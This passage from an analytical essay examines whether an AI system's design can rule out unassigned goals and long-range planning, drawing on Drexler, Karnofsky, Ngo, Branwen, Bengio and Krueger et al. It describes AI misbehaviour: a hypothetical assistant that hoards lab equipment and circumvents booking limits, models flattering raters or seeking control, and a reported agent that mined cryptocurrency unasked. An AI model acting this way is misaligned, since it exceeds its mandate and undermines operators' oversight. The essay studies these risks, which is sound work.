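# Can an AI system's design rule out goals and long-range planning? How to judge the claim

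## Stating the claim: what a design would have to rule out

Safety by design is the idea that engineers can rule out dangerous behaviour by the way they build an AI system, before anyone tests for it. Many AI systems consist of several parts, usually including a large language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text), joined by ordinary software. Some designers argue that if each part is limited enough, the whole system will form no goals of its own and will not plan far ahead. They worry that a capable AI agent, a system that acts over many steps to reach a goal, could do a great deal of harm if it had the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) presents the most developed proposal of this kind, the Scientist AI, a system intended to explain the world instead of acting in it.

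A designer has to say exactly what the design rules out before anyone can judge the claim. "No goals" and "no long-range planning" each have several meanings, and a system can meet one meaning of a phrase but not another.

### A research assistant in five parts

A battery laboratory might use an AI research assistant to find an additive that slows the ageing of its cells. The assistant's predictor estimates the result of a given experiment. Its proposer lists possible next steps, such as reading a paper, running a simulation or testing a mixture, and its scorer rates numerically how promising each step looks. Its memory holds the question and the record of everything so far. Its tool runner carries out the chosen step by searching a database, running code or sending a job to the lab's test bench.

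Each of these is a component, meaning a part that was built separately or that the system calls separately. The scaffold is the ordinary program that calls them in turn. On each pass, it reads the memory, collects ten possible steps from the proposer, gets the predictor's estimate and the scorer's rating for each, sends the top-rated step to the tool runner, and writes the result back to memory before starting again. The architecture consists of the components, the connections between them, and the training each one went through. The definition includes training because two scorers with identical wiring can behave quite differently if one learned from chemists' opinions and the other from which past projects succeeded.

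The assistant is invented, but its design is ordinary. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes multi-agent systems for cosmology research and represents each agent as a triple of a language model, the context it receives and the tools it can use. The triple does not include a goal, which appears only in the description of the whole system. That system starts from a research problem and chooses each action based on the goal, the tools and the context so far.

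### What counts as a goal

Goal-directed behaviour reliably brings about an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. The adjusting matters more. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at reducing the flow, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

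Their toy case is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. A quarter of the time it slides the opposite way from the one it chose, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left passes the test. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar test on rats, in which psychologists move the water in a maze and see whether the rat stops going to the old spot after very little retraining. If it keeps going there, it probably has a habit and not a goal.

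None of this requires anyone to find a goal inside the animal, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account on that point. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) asks how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or follow the program (the design stance), but with the best machines of the day neither was practical, even for the designers. The opponent's best hope was to assume that the machine had the goals of chess and work out the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and explicitly said that adopting it does not commit anyone to the view that the computer really has desires.

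The stance can be applied to anything, but it adds predictive power only in some cases. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considered a lectern that "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already. The stance adds much more when predicting what a chess computer will do. Dennett held that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He also distinguished the claim that talk of beliefs and desires captures a pattern in behaviour from the claim that a matching pattern inside the thing produces that behaviour. People tend to merge these claims, but the first can be true when the second is false.

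Dennett describes a chess program that seemed to have a goal, though nothing in the program represented it. The designer of a competing program complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) suggests two ways this could happen. Perhaps the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, the search will reach the queen far too soon. Or perhaps the program has poor tactics for holding the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, the way the opponents play explains much of the behaviour.

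Cummins would not say that such a program believes it should bring the queen out. Calling this unintended tendency a goal seems a stretch too, since there is no reason to think the program would find another route for the queen if an opponent closed the first. Still, a designer who searches a system for a stored goal and finds none has learned rather little about how it will behave. The behaviour causes the harm, whether or not anything inside the system represents the outcome it leads to. A represented goal also matters because it might carry the behaviour over into situations nobody tested. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, and they examine both the behaviour and the internals.

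Goals also differ in where they come from. The battery assistant's goal of finding an additive is assigned, because the lab gave it that goal. An unassigned goal is an outcome that a system works towards although no designer or user asked for it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between autonomy in means, where a system chooses how to reach a goal someone set, and autonomy in ends, where it sets the goal itself. Subgoals are harder to classify. Nobody asked the assistant to read a particular paper, but reading it is part of the job. Miehling and colleagues observe that as agents pass subtasks down a chain, the original instruction constrains each new subgoal less and less. So a designer who promises "no unassigned goals" should also say which subgoals the task includes. A reasonable rule is that a subgoal belongs to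 the task only while the task still requires it.

### Planning and horizon

Planning is choosing present actions by working out what they would lead to later. This requires something that can predict those consequences, usually a world model. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses the term in its usual sense, where a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action: s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). The assistant's predictor is a world model in this sense, where s is the state of the research and a is an experiment.

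The horizon is how far ahead a consequence can be and still influence a choice. Designers state it in steps or in time, and a single step can take a long time. For example, one step of the battery assistant might be a three-month ageing test, so an assistant that looks "only one step ahead" would still be choosing based on consequences three months away.

### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who calls a system safe because of its parts may be making any of these claims:

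- **Claim A:** no component pursues goals.
- **Claim B:** the assembled system pursues no unassigned goal.
- **Claim C:** the system cannot plan beyond a stated horizon.

Evidence usually concerns A, since engineers can examine components one at a time, but the public cares about B and C. Even A can be a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale on which one system has no goal, another keeps a goal only within a single context, and a third keeps its goal despite distractions.

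Suppose A holds for the battery assistant, so the predictor only estimates, the scorer only rates, and so on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent as having a goal, something that generates courses of action, a persistent memory, and an interface to an environment. Foster notes that a language model by itself doesn't meet this definition, because it has no lasting memory and pursues nothing from one interaction to the next. No component of the assistant meets it either, but the assistant as a whole does, with the lab's question as its goal.

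So far that goal is assigned, and B still holds. But suppose the test bench has a queue, and the scorer learned from the records of past projects. Projects that booked the bench early and often tended to do well, so the scorer rates booking steps highly, and the assistant starts to fill the calendar. When the lab caps the number of bookings, the refusal goes into memory, the proposer lists other ways to get time (splitting one job into two, or using another project's code), and the scorer ranks those highest. The system now reliably holds the bench and changes its methods when one is blocked, which is more than the chess program did with its queen. If the bookings continue after the last sample is finished, they fall outside any reading of the task. B is then false, even though an inspector who checks the components one by one will find each doing its narrow job.

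Kenton and colleagues mention the same possibility in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward: parts that are not agents, trained in separate phases with different aims, can form a goal-directed whole. Miehling and colleagues make the case for it in systems of language models. They rely mostly on mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience, offer little measurement of actual systems, and say that such emergence is not automatic. Many systems made of modest parts will never do anything like hoard a test bench, but A does not settle the matter.

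A does not imply C either, and this example does not depend on bad luck. The predictor forecasts one experiment ahead. A programmer can change the scaffold so that it feeds the predicted result back in as if it had already happened, then tries each possible next experiment from there: s<sub>t+2</sub> = f(f(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), a<sub>t+1</sub>). With ten proposals at each stage, three rounds produce 1,000 imagined sequences. The scorer rates the final state of each sequence, and the tool runner carries out the first step of the best one. The system now plans three experiments ahead, although the programmer changed only a few lines of code and none of the components.

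B and C also don't imply each other. An assistant could plan a year ahead while doing nothing but looking for an additive, and another could hoard the bench one booking at a time without planning past tomorrow.

### Where the system ends

All three claims depend on what counts as the system. One reader illustrated this with chess in a reply to the announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In the example, a model takes a position and a legal move and returns a number for how good the move is. A teacher might use it to mark homework, and nobody would say it was trying to win. But a short script could, without changing the model, have it grade every legal move and then play the one with the highest grade. Together, the model and script would be a chess player, perhaps a very strong one, and the best way to predict its moves would be to assume it is trying to win.

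Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is a general condition. They hold that before anyone can say whether a thing is an agent, an observer must choose a boundary around it and decide what counts as the source of an action, as a meaningful goal and as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having 20° as its goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency part of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The dispute matters little for judging a particular design, because once the boundary is fixed, whether the thing inside it steers towards an outcome and adapts is a factual question. The practical danger is that a designer might draw the boundary around the model to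 argue for safety and around the whole product to advertise what it can do.

A boundary can also leave out people who belong inside it. If the battery lab replaces the tool runner with a technician who always carries out the top-rated step and types in the result, the loop is the same as before. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own proposal would become an agent if someone kept asking it what to do to achieve some goal and feeding it the results.

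The claim also needs to state the domain it covers. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that a chess bot does not seek out more games, bait weak opponents or protest at an illegal move. Describing the bot as "trying to win" predicts its moves well, but is a poor guide to what it does outside the game. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied that chess systems are safe because so few actions are open to them, not because they lack goals. This disagreement is more about the meaning of "goals" than about what the bot does. For the battery assistant, the list of tools sets the domain, so the claim would need to be judged again if email or a purchasing account were added.

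A usable statement for the assistant might then read as follows. The system consists of the five components, the scaffold and any technician who acts on its output. Within the lab's network and budget, it works only towards finding an additive and doing whatever reading, simulation and testing that search still needs. None of its choices depends on consequences more than two experiments or thirty days away.

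Checking such a statement starts with training. Kenton and colleagues explain why with a thermostat. It would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so much of its goal-directedness comes from the process that made it. The same applies to a scorer and the records it learned from. The second check is how the system's parts are connected, which is where the bench-hoarding and the three-step planning arose. The third is how people use the outputs, since a technician can close a feedback loop the designer left open. The fourth is the limits on memory, time and outside contact, on which a figure like thirty days depends. Tests of behaviour and of the model's internals come last. As Foster points out, a system that works out its course of action while running has no finished policy to inspect beforehand. Testers can therefore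 only sample what it does, and they sample better when they already know which unassigned goals the training and the connections make likely.

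## Weighing the case for systems built from limited services

The argument that limited parts make a safe whole took shape before language models were very useful. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity recommender GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He objected that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He thought a tool was the better default.

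### Calculating without executing

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores each on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all software. He also saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, since nothing in its instructions depends on the user agreeing.

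He expected people to object that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that the tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays what it would collect and why, and people can drop the approval step for particular kinds of request once those have proved safe.

This is an argument for claim B, that the assembled system pursues no unassigned goal, but not for claim C, the limit on how far ahead a system plans. A route planner, for example, chooses the first turn because of where it leads hundreds of kilometres later, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could plan decades ahead as long as it only displayed the plan. The argument also covers only what the system displays, not what people do with it, so it fails for a battery lab whose technician carries out every top-rated step.

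Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that displaying the answer is harder than it sounds. A chess program's full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. The program must therefore be made to select a shorter explanation, and selecting a good one means predicting what the user will believe after reading it. Whether the program selects for accurate beliefs or for good outcomes, it ends up steering the user. In the first case, it can do well with a self-fulfilling prediction. In the second, it can do well with a falsehood that gets the user to do the right thing.

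K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offers an answer to part of this. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) distinguishes advice optimised for its actual results from advice optimised for the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose the battery assistant has two recommendations. One is worth 10 if followed, but the chemists find it odd and would follow it one time in five. The other is worth 6, and they would follow it nine times in ten. If the system is scored on what actually happens, the odd recommendation has an expected score of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and the familiar one 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The system could raise the 2 to 9 by describing the odd recommendation so persuasively that the chemists follow it nine times in ten. If the system is scored on what would happen if they followed the advice, the recommendations score 10 and 6, and persuasion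 doesn't change either score.

That removes the reward for manipulation, but it doesn't make the tree of billions of positions any easier to explain. Drexler also warns that competition may still favour systems with appealing messages.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software by default makes suggestions and leaves people to act on them. He argued that this only seems to be the default because people don't notice the software that acts without human approval, such as programs that reallocate a computer's memory, adjust a car's fuel mix or place trading orders.

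### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler's report extends the idea from one program to an economy of programs. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. His term "comprehensive AI services" refers to a collection that covers every task, including developing new services.

Translation is his main example. The system takes in text and outputs a translation, which completes the task. Deep knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology might improve the translation, but it would not give the system anything to pursue afterward.

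Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make such a system safer, though people who worry about AI have often assumed that the harder a system is optimised, the more it will be able to do. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its builders left out whatever didn't make it faster. Similarly, if training rewards only results within a bounded task and penalises computation and side effects, it should remove abilities the task does not need. He concludes that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

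That prediction has held up poorly. Language models translate well and can also plan a journey. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems, but that a single general model had come to provide many different services. He added, correctly, that a general model can still fill a narrow role, but a narrow role protects less than a narrow ability. A translation system that cannot plan still cannot plan whatever it is connected to, while a general model used for translation can start planning as soon as someone changes its instructions.

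Other limits in the report do not depend on specialisation. A component cannot use information it never received. A program that restarts from the same saved state accumulates nothing between jobs, and a fixed time limit ends the job. These limits are Drexler's best support for claim C, but they must also apply to the scaffold and the memory. Otherwise a programmer can get round them by feeding a one-step predictor its own output, as in the battery assistant.

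Drexler also argues that a collection of rational AI systems need not behave like one big maximiser. Many people had inferred that it would from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that anything whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some score over outcomes. Drexler replies that there is no standard way to add up the aims of several agents. Services can compete for a job or criticise each other's work, and a client can consult one without the other. An individual service can also meet the theorem's conditions trivially, since a system that acts only once has no chance to be inconsistent.

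I find no gap in this as a reply to the inference, but it shows only that combined services *need* not act as one agent, and claim B says that they do not. <br>

Drexler leaves claim B open, so a designer can't accurately cite his report as proof of it. He expects unintended interactions among services to be routine, allows that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour, and writes that no bright line separates agents from non-agents.

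### Automated research without a single agent

Drexler argues that advances in AI can speed up further advances without any system improving itself. AI research consists of tasks like developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires all-round competence. If AI can learn to do any human task, it can learn to do these one at a time. Nobody would then need the kind of AI people classically feared, which rewrites itself and becomes more capable and harder to control with each round.

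Self-driving cars show that learning can be separated from acting. The manufacturer pools data from the whole fleet, trains centrally, tests the result and sends out an update, instead of each car learning from its own mistakes. Because the data is pooled, a fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car. The separation also helps anyone judging the design, because the cars run the same version that the testers examined.

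If a research process like this can produce any capability on request, agents are just one of its products. Drexler expects people to want some agents with stable, bounded jobs, but sees no compelling value in a general agent that modifies itself. This removes one reason to build a system with its own goals, but it does not settle whether the research process as a whole has goals. Something still has to choose the next experiment, and the battery assistant's bench-hoarding came from that choice.

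Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report, considered how the approach would apply to curing cancer. People would divide the work into narrower tasks, with a lot of help from AI, and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours to months, and that most people would accept the delay for a safer system. He estimated an around 50% chance that this approach, combined with ordinary vigilance, would avert a global catastrophe from AI.

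### Separating proposing, evaluating and executing

Drexler later adapted the argument to language models in *The Open Agency Model*. An open agency works more like an organisation than a person. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose many plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the plans and help people choose. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while monitors watch the results and trigger revisions.

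Drexler says explicitly that very capable models could fill every role, even though the labour is divided. So the argument no longer needs claim A, that no component pursues goals. It also doesn't make claim C, since he recommends open agencies for jobs that need long plans, like building a factory or developing a drug. The argument now depends entirely on the relationships between the roles, which are meant to secure claim B. Because one system has to pass its plan to another, the plan must be in a form that others can read, and the critics can reject one that is poorly explained.

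The battery assistant is already built roughly this way, from a proposer, a scorer and a tool runner, yet it still hoarded the test bench. It lacked an independent critic. A second scorer that had learned what each booking contributed to the result might have flagged the excess bookings. But one trained on the same project records as the first would probably have given similar scores, so how differently the critics are trained matters more than how many there are.

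A reader of the post raised a similar worry, that even if the individual agents are mostly aligned, there is immense pressure on the whole system to obtain a larger budget. Another reader answered that every deception leaves a record, and that people will stop using a model they catch lying. The first reader reasonably replied that this did not address the worry, which was about the overall system, where no individual agent needs to lie.

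### Whether the work divides

The case for limited services assumes that work can be divided sensibly among them. Richard Ngo (2019) doubts this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. To write his essay, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and a good deal of background knowledge. That impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold this understanding and pass it to another that did the writing.

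Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it connects to the others. He argues that systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to do better, because people are not clever enough to know which divisions are best. And if any useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the brain, and calling something a service is no longer a reason to think it is safe. In summary, he argues that it is hard to make powerful services individually safe and hard to combine weak ones into a competitive system.

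Ngo also asks what would combine the services. A service that assigns work to all the others would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans over long periods. If it is goal-directed, every other service becomes a means to its goal. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that this overseer could also consist of bounded services, in which case they disagree about how well such an overseer would perform.

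Drexler argued for dividing the work partly because he expected training a single system on everything to go badly. In 2019 he could cite how hard it was to transfer skills even between similar video games. Language models have since greatly weakened that point. They have also weakened Ngo's point, though less, by giving modules a way to exchange fairly subtle ideas in ordinary, readable text. That text may leave out part of what a model used to produce it, so being able to read the messages doesn't make the system transparent.

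One forum commenter conjectured that training a whole network of services end to end makes it equivalent to some utility-maximising agent, if the network can be written as a stochastic computation graph. Such a graph is a diagram of calculations, some of them random, through which a training procedure can trace how each part affected the final score. As an example of joint training, a language model might supply a keyboard's autocorrect, a translation service and several text classifiers. Each could send its errors back to the shared model, which would adjust to serve them all.

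Nobody in the exchange offered a proof, and the commenter doubted that service networks would usually fit the description. "Some utility-maximising agent" is also a weak conclusion, given that a system which acts only once already qualifies. What matters more is the score. For the three kinds of service it might be a weighted sum of their errors:

L = w<sub>1</sub>L<sub>autocorrect</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>L<sub>translation</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>L<sub>classification</sub>

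Each term in L depends on one piece of text at a time, so joint training on L does not reward the network for effects next month. If the company instead trained every part on whether customers renewed after a year, training would adjust the autocorrect, the translator and the classifiers to influence renewals a year later. Joint training therefore threatens A and B when the shared score depends on distant outcomes, and a designer who relies on separate parts should say whether those parts share a score.

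### Whether tools survive competition

Even a sound design may not stay as it is. Gwern Branwen (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which choose their own actions will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them commercially.

The commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, which says that the slow steps in a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the decision. The better the algorithm gets, the more its owner gains by removing the overseer. Something similar happened in advanced chess, where people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the other side's human errors.

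The strength of this pressure depends on how long approval takes relative to the work. If the battery lab runs a 90-day ageing test and a chemist takes a day to approve it, removing the chemist cuts the total from 91 days to 90. If the step is a ten-minute simulation and approval takes an hour, removing the chemist makes the process seven times as fast. A promise to keep people in the loop is much easier to believe in the first case.

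The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose its data. Suppose the lab wants to find the temperature at which an additive breaks down, to within 1% of the possible range. If it fixes the settings in advance, it needs about 100 tests. If it uses earlier results to choose each setting, halving the remaining range each time, it needs seven. Branwen adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, because an agent can always learn to only answer questions, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance, not the effort needed to check the system.

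Branwen defines agency broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. The seven-test search would also qualify, and it is no reason for alarm. So this half of the argument counts against a very strict reading of claim A, but provides little evidence about unassigned goals. McCluskey argued, in Drexler's favour, that high intelligence does not require broad goals about the world. He wrote that it would be a clear sign of danger if developers found they had to adopt such goals to compete.

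Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI where speed matters, as on battlefields and in markets. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed there, and a system that could make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. Ngo replies that a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's advice has no reason to stay. In his view, the narrow systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

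In the 2019 report, he also concedes that it is possible, or even likely, that people will build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and he expects general agents to arrive unless somebody actively prevents them. In 2023 he wrote that dangerous agents might emerge easily and perhaps unavoidably. He argues that society can get the benefits of advanced AI without such agents, and might use its other AI services to defend itself against them. This argument is about what to build, so it can't be used to establish what a given company has built.

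### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum post, examines how accurate Karnofsky's default picture has been as a forecast. It has predicted products poorly. In May 2025 OpenAI launched Codex as an agent that takes a programming task, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. As of late 2026, agents that work for hours without step-by-step approval are a main product of the leading laboratories.

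Karnofsky was right that calculating and executing can be separated. The same language model can suggest a command in a chat window or, inside a scaffold, run it. But programmers who leave out the execution step can easily add it back, and customers turned out to want it.

Drexler's predictions about structure were more accurate. Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research feature describes a lead agent that plans a search, subagents that pursue parts of it in parallel, and a separate agent that adds the citations. At its launch, Codex also looked much like one of his bounded services, since each task ran in its own isolated container. But he was wrong to expect a different specialised system for each job. He was also wrong about demand for agents, at least if "no compelling value" covers the general-purpose ones now on sale.

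Branwen and Ngo foresaw that people would want agents and would approve fewer of the agents' steps. However, the agents on sale mostly do jobs that customers assign, and an agent that fixes software for a day is still very different from one told to maximise shareholder value. We have to measure how long a task these agents can finish, but claim C is already hard to make about a product marketed for its ability to keep working.

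AI systems have also become modular in a way that gives less protection than Drexler hoped for in 2019. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent and the subagents are models from the same family. When models from one family propose the plans, carry them out and check the results, a bias that one of them acquired in training may well be present in the others.

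## Checking what each component was trained to do

The battery assistant's scorer learned to favor booking the test bench from the records of past projects, and a description of its function would not have shown this. To find out whether a component could bring a goal into a system, an assessor has to look at its training signal, the measure used to adjust it during training.

### Prediction, imitation and reward

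Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they show the model an enormous amount of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. They collect the text beforehand, so the model's outputs can't change it. A model that forecasts battery ageing can learn in the same way from old test data.

Unlike batteries, people have aims, and they usually write for a purpose. Researchers at Anthropic point out that a model must learn rich patterns of thought to predict text accurately. For example, it will continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 much better if it can multiply, and it will predict a negotiator's next email better if it can work out what the negotiator wants. Predicting human text therefore amounts to imitating people, including people pursuing goals.

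The second stage is usually reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes three kinds. In the first, a model learns to reason at length before answering problems whose answers a program can check. In the second, it learns to complete tasks by using software tools and working with people. In the third, it learns to behave in ways that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they will approve of. This third goal is vague, and a model can meet it by flattering the raters or withholding information from them.

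Bengio argues that these stages together produce goals nobody specified. Through imitation, the system learns patterns of behaviour from people who had goals, such as staying alive. Reward then strengthens whatever works, and staying in operation or gaining control helps with almost any task. After training, the system receives no more rewards but keeps behaving as if it did. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result "implicit agency", which is close to what an unassigned goal means here.

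*Goals Without Authors*, by LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, describes a real case. Researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had, without being asked, opened a connection to an outside computer and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. We can't tell from the incident how much of the behaviour came from imitation and how much from reward, and LawZero acknowledges that studies of such behaviour often don't identify its source.

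Cohen and Hutter are much less worried about imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a harmful subroutine inside the imitator. Their conclusion is only about extinction, so it could still be true if a proposer copied chemists' habit of overbooking the bench.

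For signals other than imitation, an assessor can get a fair idea of the risk from how far the signal depends on outcomes, how long it waits for them, and how much of the world lies in between:

| Training signal | Dependence on outcomes | Wait | What lies between output and signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting fixed data | None | None | Nothing |
| Whether a maths answer is correct | Only the answer itself | Until the reasoning ends | The model's own reasoning |
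| A person's rating of one reply | The rater's reaction | Minutes | One person's judgement |
| Whether an agent finished a task | The state of the files or website afterwards | Minutes to days | Tools, other software, sometimes people |
| Whether customers renew after a year | What customers do | A year | Much of the customers' lives and work |

The last column matters because a model could influence anything in it to get a better score. Imitation of human text belongs in the top row because its training signal doesn't depend on any outcome, but a model can still pick up goals from the text. A place near the top of the table is therefore weaker evidence that a language model lacks goals than that a model of battery ageing does.

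### How far ahead a reward reaches

Reinforcement learning has to decide how much a later reward counts. Most methods use a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to maximise

r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t. Suppose an action costs 1 now and gains 3 at the next step. Its value is −1 + 3γ, which is positive only if γ is greater than 1/3. At γ = 0.3 the action is worth −0.1 and training discourages it. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 1.7 and training encourages it.

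The weights 1, γ, γ<sup>2</sup> and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough horizon of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Multiplying by the length of a step converts this into time. For the battery assistant, γ = 0.9 means a horizon of 100 minutes if each step is a ten-minute simulation, and two and a half years if each step is a three-month ageing test.

Rewards beyond this horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance counts for about 5 now, enough to outweigh a small immediate penalty. When developers set γ to 1, as they often do for tasks that end, the formula gives no limit, and the horizon is the end of the task. Discounting alone therefore can't support a claim that no choice depends on consequences more than two experiments away, which would require a hard limit on which rewards count.

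*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows why a developer might want a long horizon. It describes an OpenAI system that learned to play a team video game with matches lasting tens of thousands of steps. Each step took 0.133 seconds and γ was 0.9993, so the horizon was about three minutes. When the researchers continued training a skilled version with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes). But Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found support for the idea that a shorter horizon can work better when the agent sees only part of its situation.

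A long horizon in the formula also does not guarantee that the model learns to act over it. If a language agent succeeds after 200 steps, the training method has to identify which steps contributed. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that one popular method, GRPO, is stable over short interactions but tends to collapse suddenly over longer ones. Another, PPO, stays stable but learns slowly, because it has to train a second model to estimate how well the task is going. The paper proposes a method that trains more steadily on long tasks. A developer's claim that "our agents can't learn that far ahead" may therefore be true only of the current training method.

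### Short-sighted learners that acted for the future

Setting γ to 0 removes every later reward from the formula. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether that is enough to make a learner ignore the future. They were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

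They built games so simple that any learner affected by this kind of opportunity would show it. In one, the learner either cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 1/2 now and loses 1 in the next round. By the same arithmetic as before, cooperating is worthwhile only if γ is greater than 1/2, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect, and with a standard learning method it did.

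The researchers then added population-based training, a technique for tuning a learner's settings. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward table didn't change and every learner still had γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. A learner that happened to cooperate nearly all the time earned about 0 per round, while one that kept defecting earned −1/2, so the cooperators got copied. This selection outweighed each learner's own training, which pushed it towards defecting.

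A learner could fail even without selection. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly received −1/2 for defecting twice in a row or 0 for cooperating twice in a row. This brought its estimates for the two actions close together, and it never settled on defecting.

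Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so tests on weak models may miss it. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result can't show how large the effect would be in a real service.

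Their remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that when one learner invests in the future, another learner gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the games but did not work well in the news simulation.

The same problem can arise when a developer chooses between checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Suppose the battery lab trains 16 predictors purely on prediction error, uses each in a different project for three months, and keeps the one whose project went best. The lab has then selected a predictor for its results. A single choice among 16 provides only four bits of information, far less than a model learns in training, and luck will account for much of the choice. But a lab that does this for every release, starting each time from the last winner, repeats that selection pressure each time. This is why the consequence-invariant training that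 Bengio and colleagues propose rules out selecting models by their results as well as rewarding them for those results.

### Short-sighted training as a safety measure

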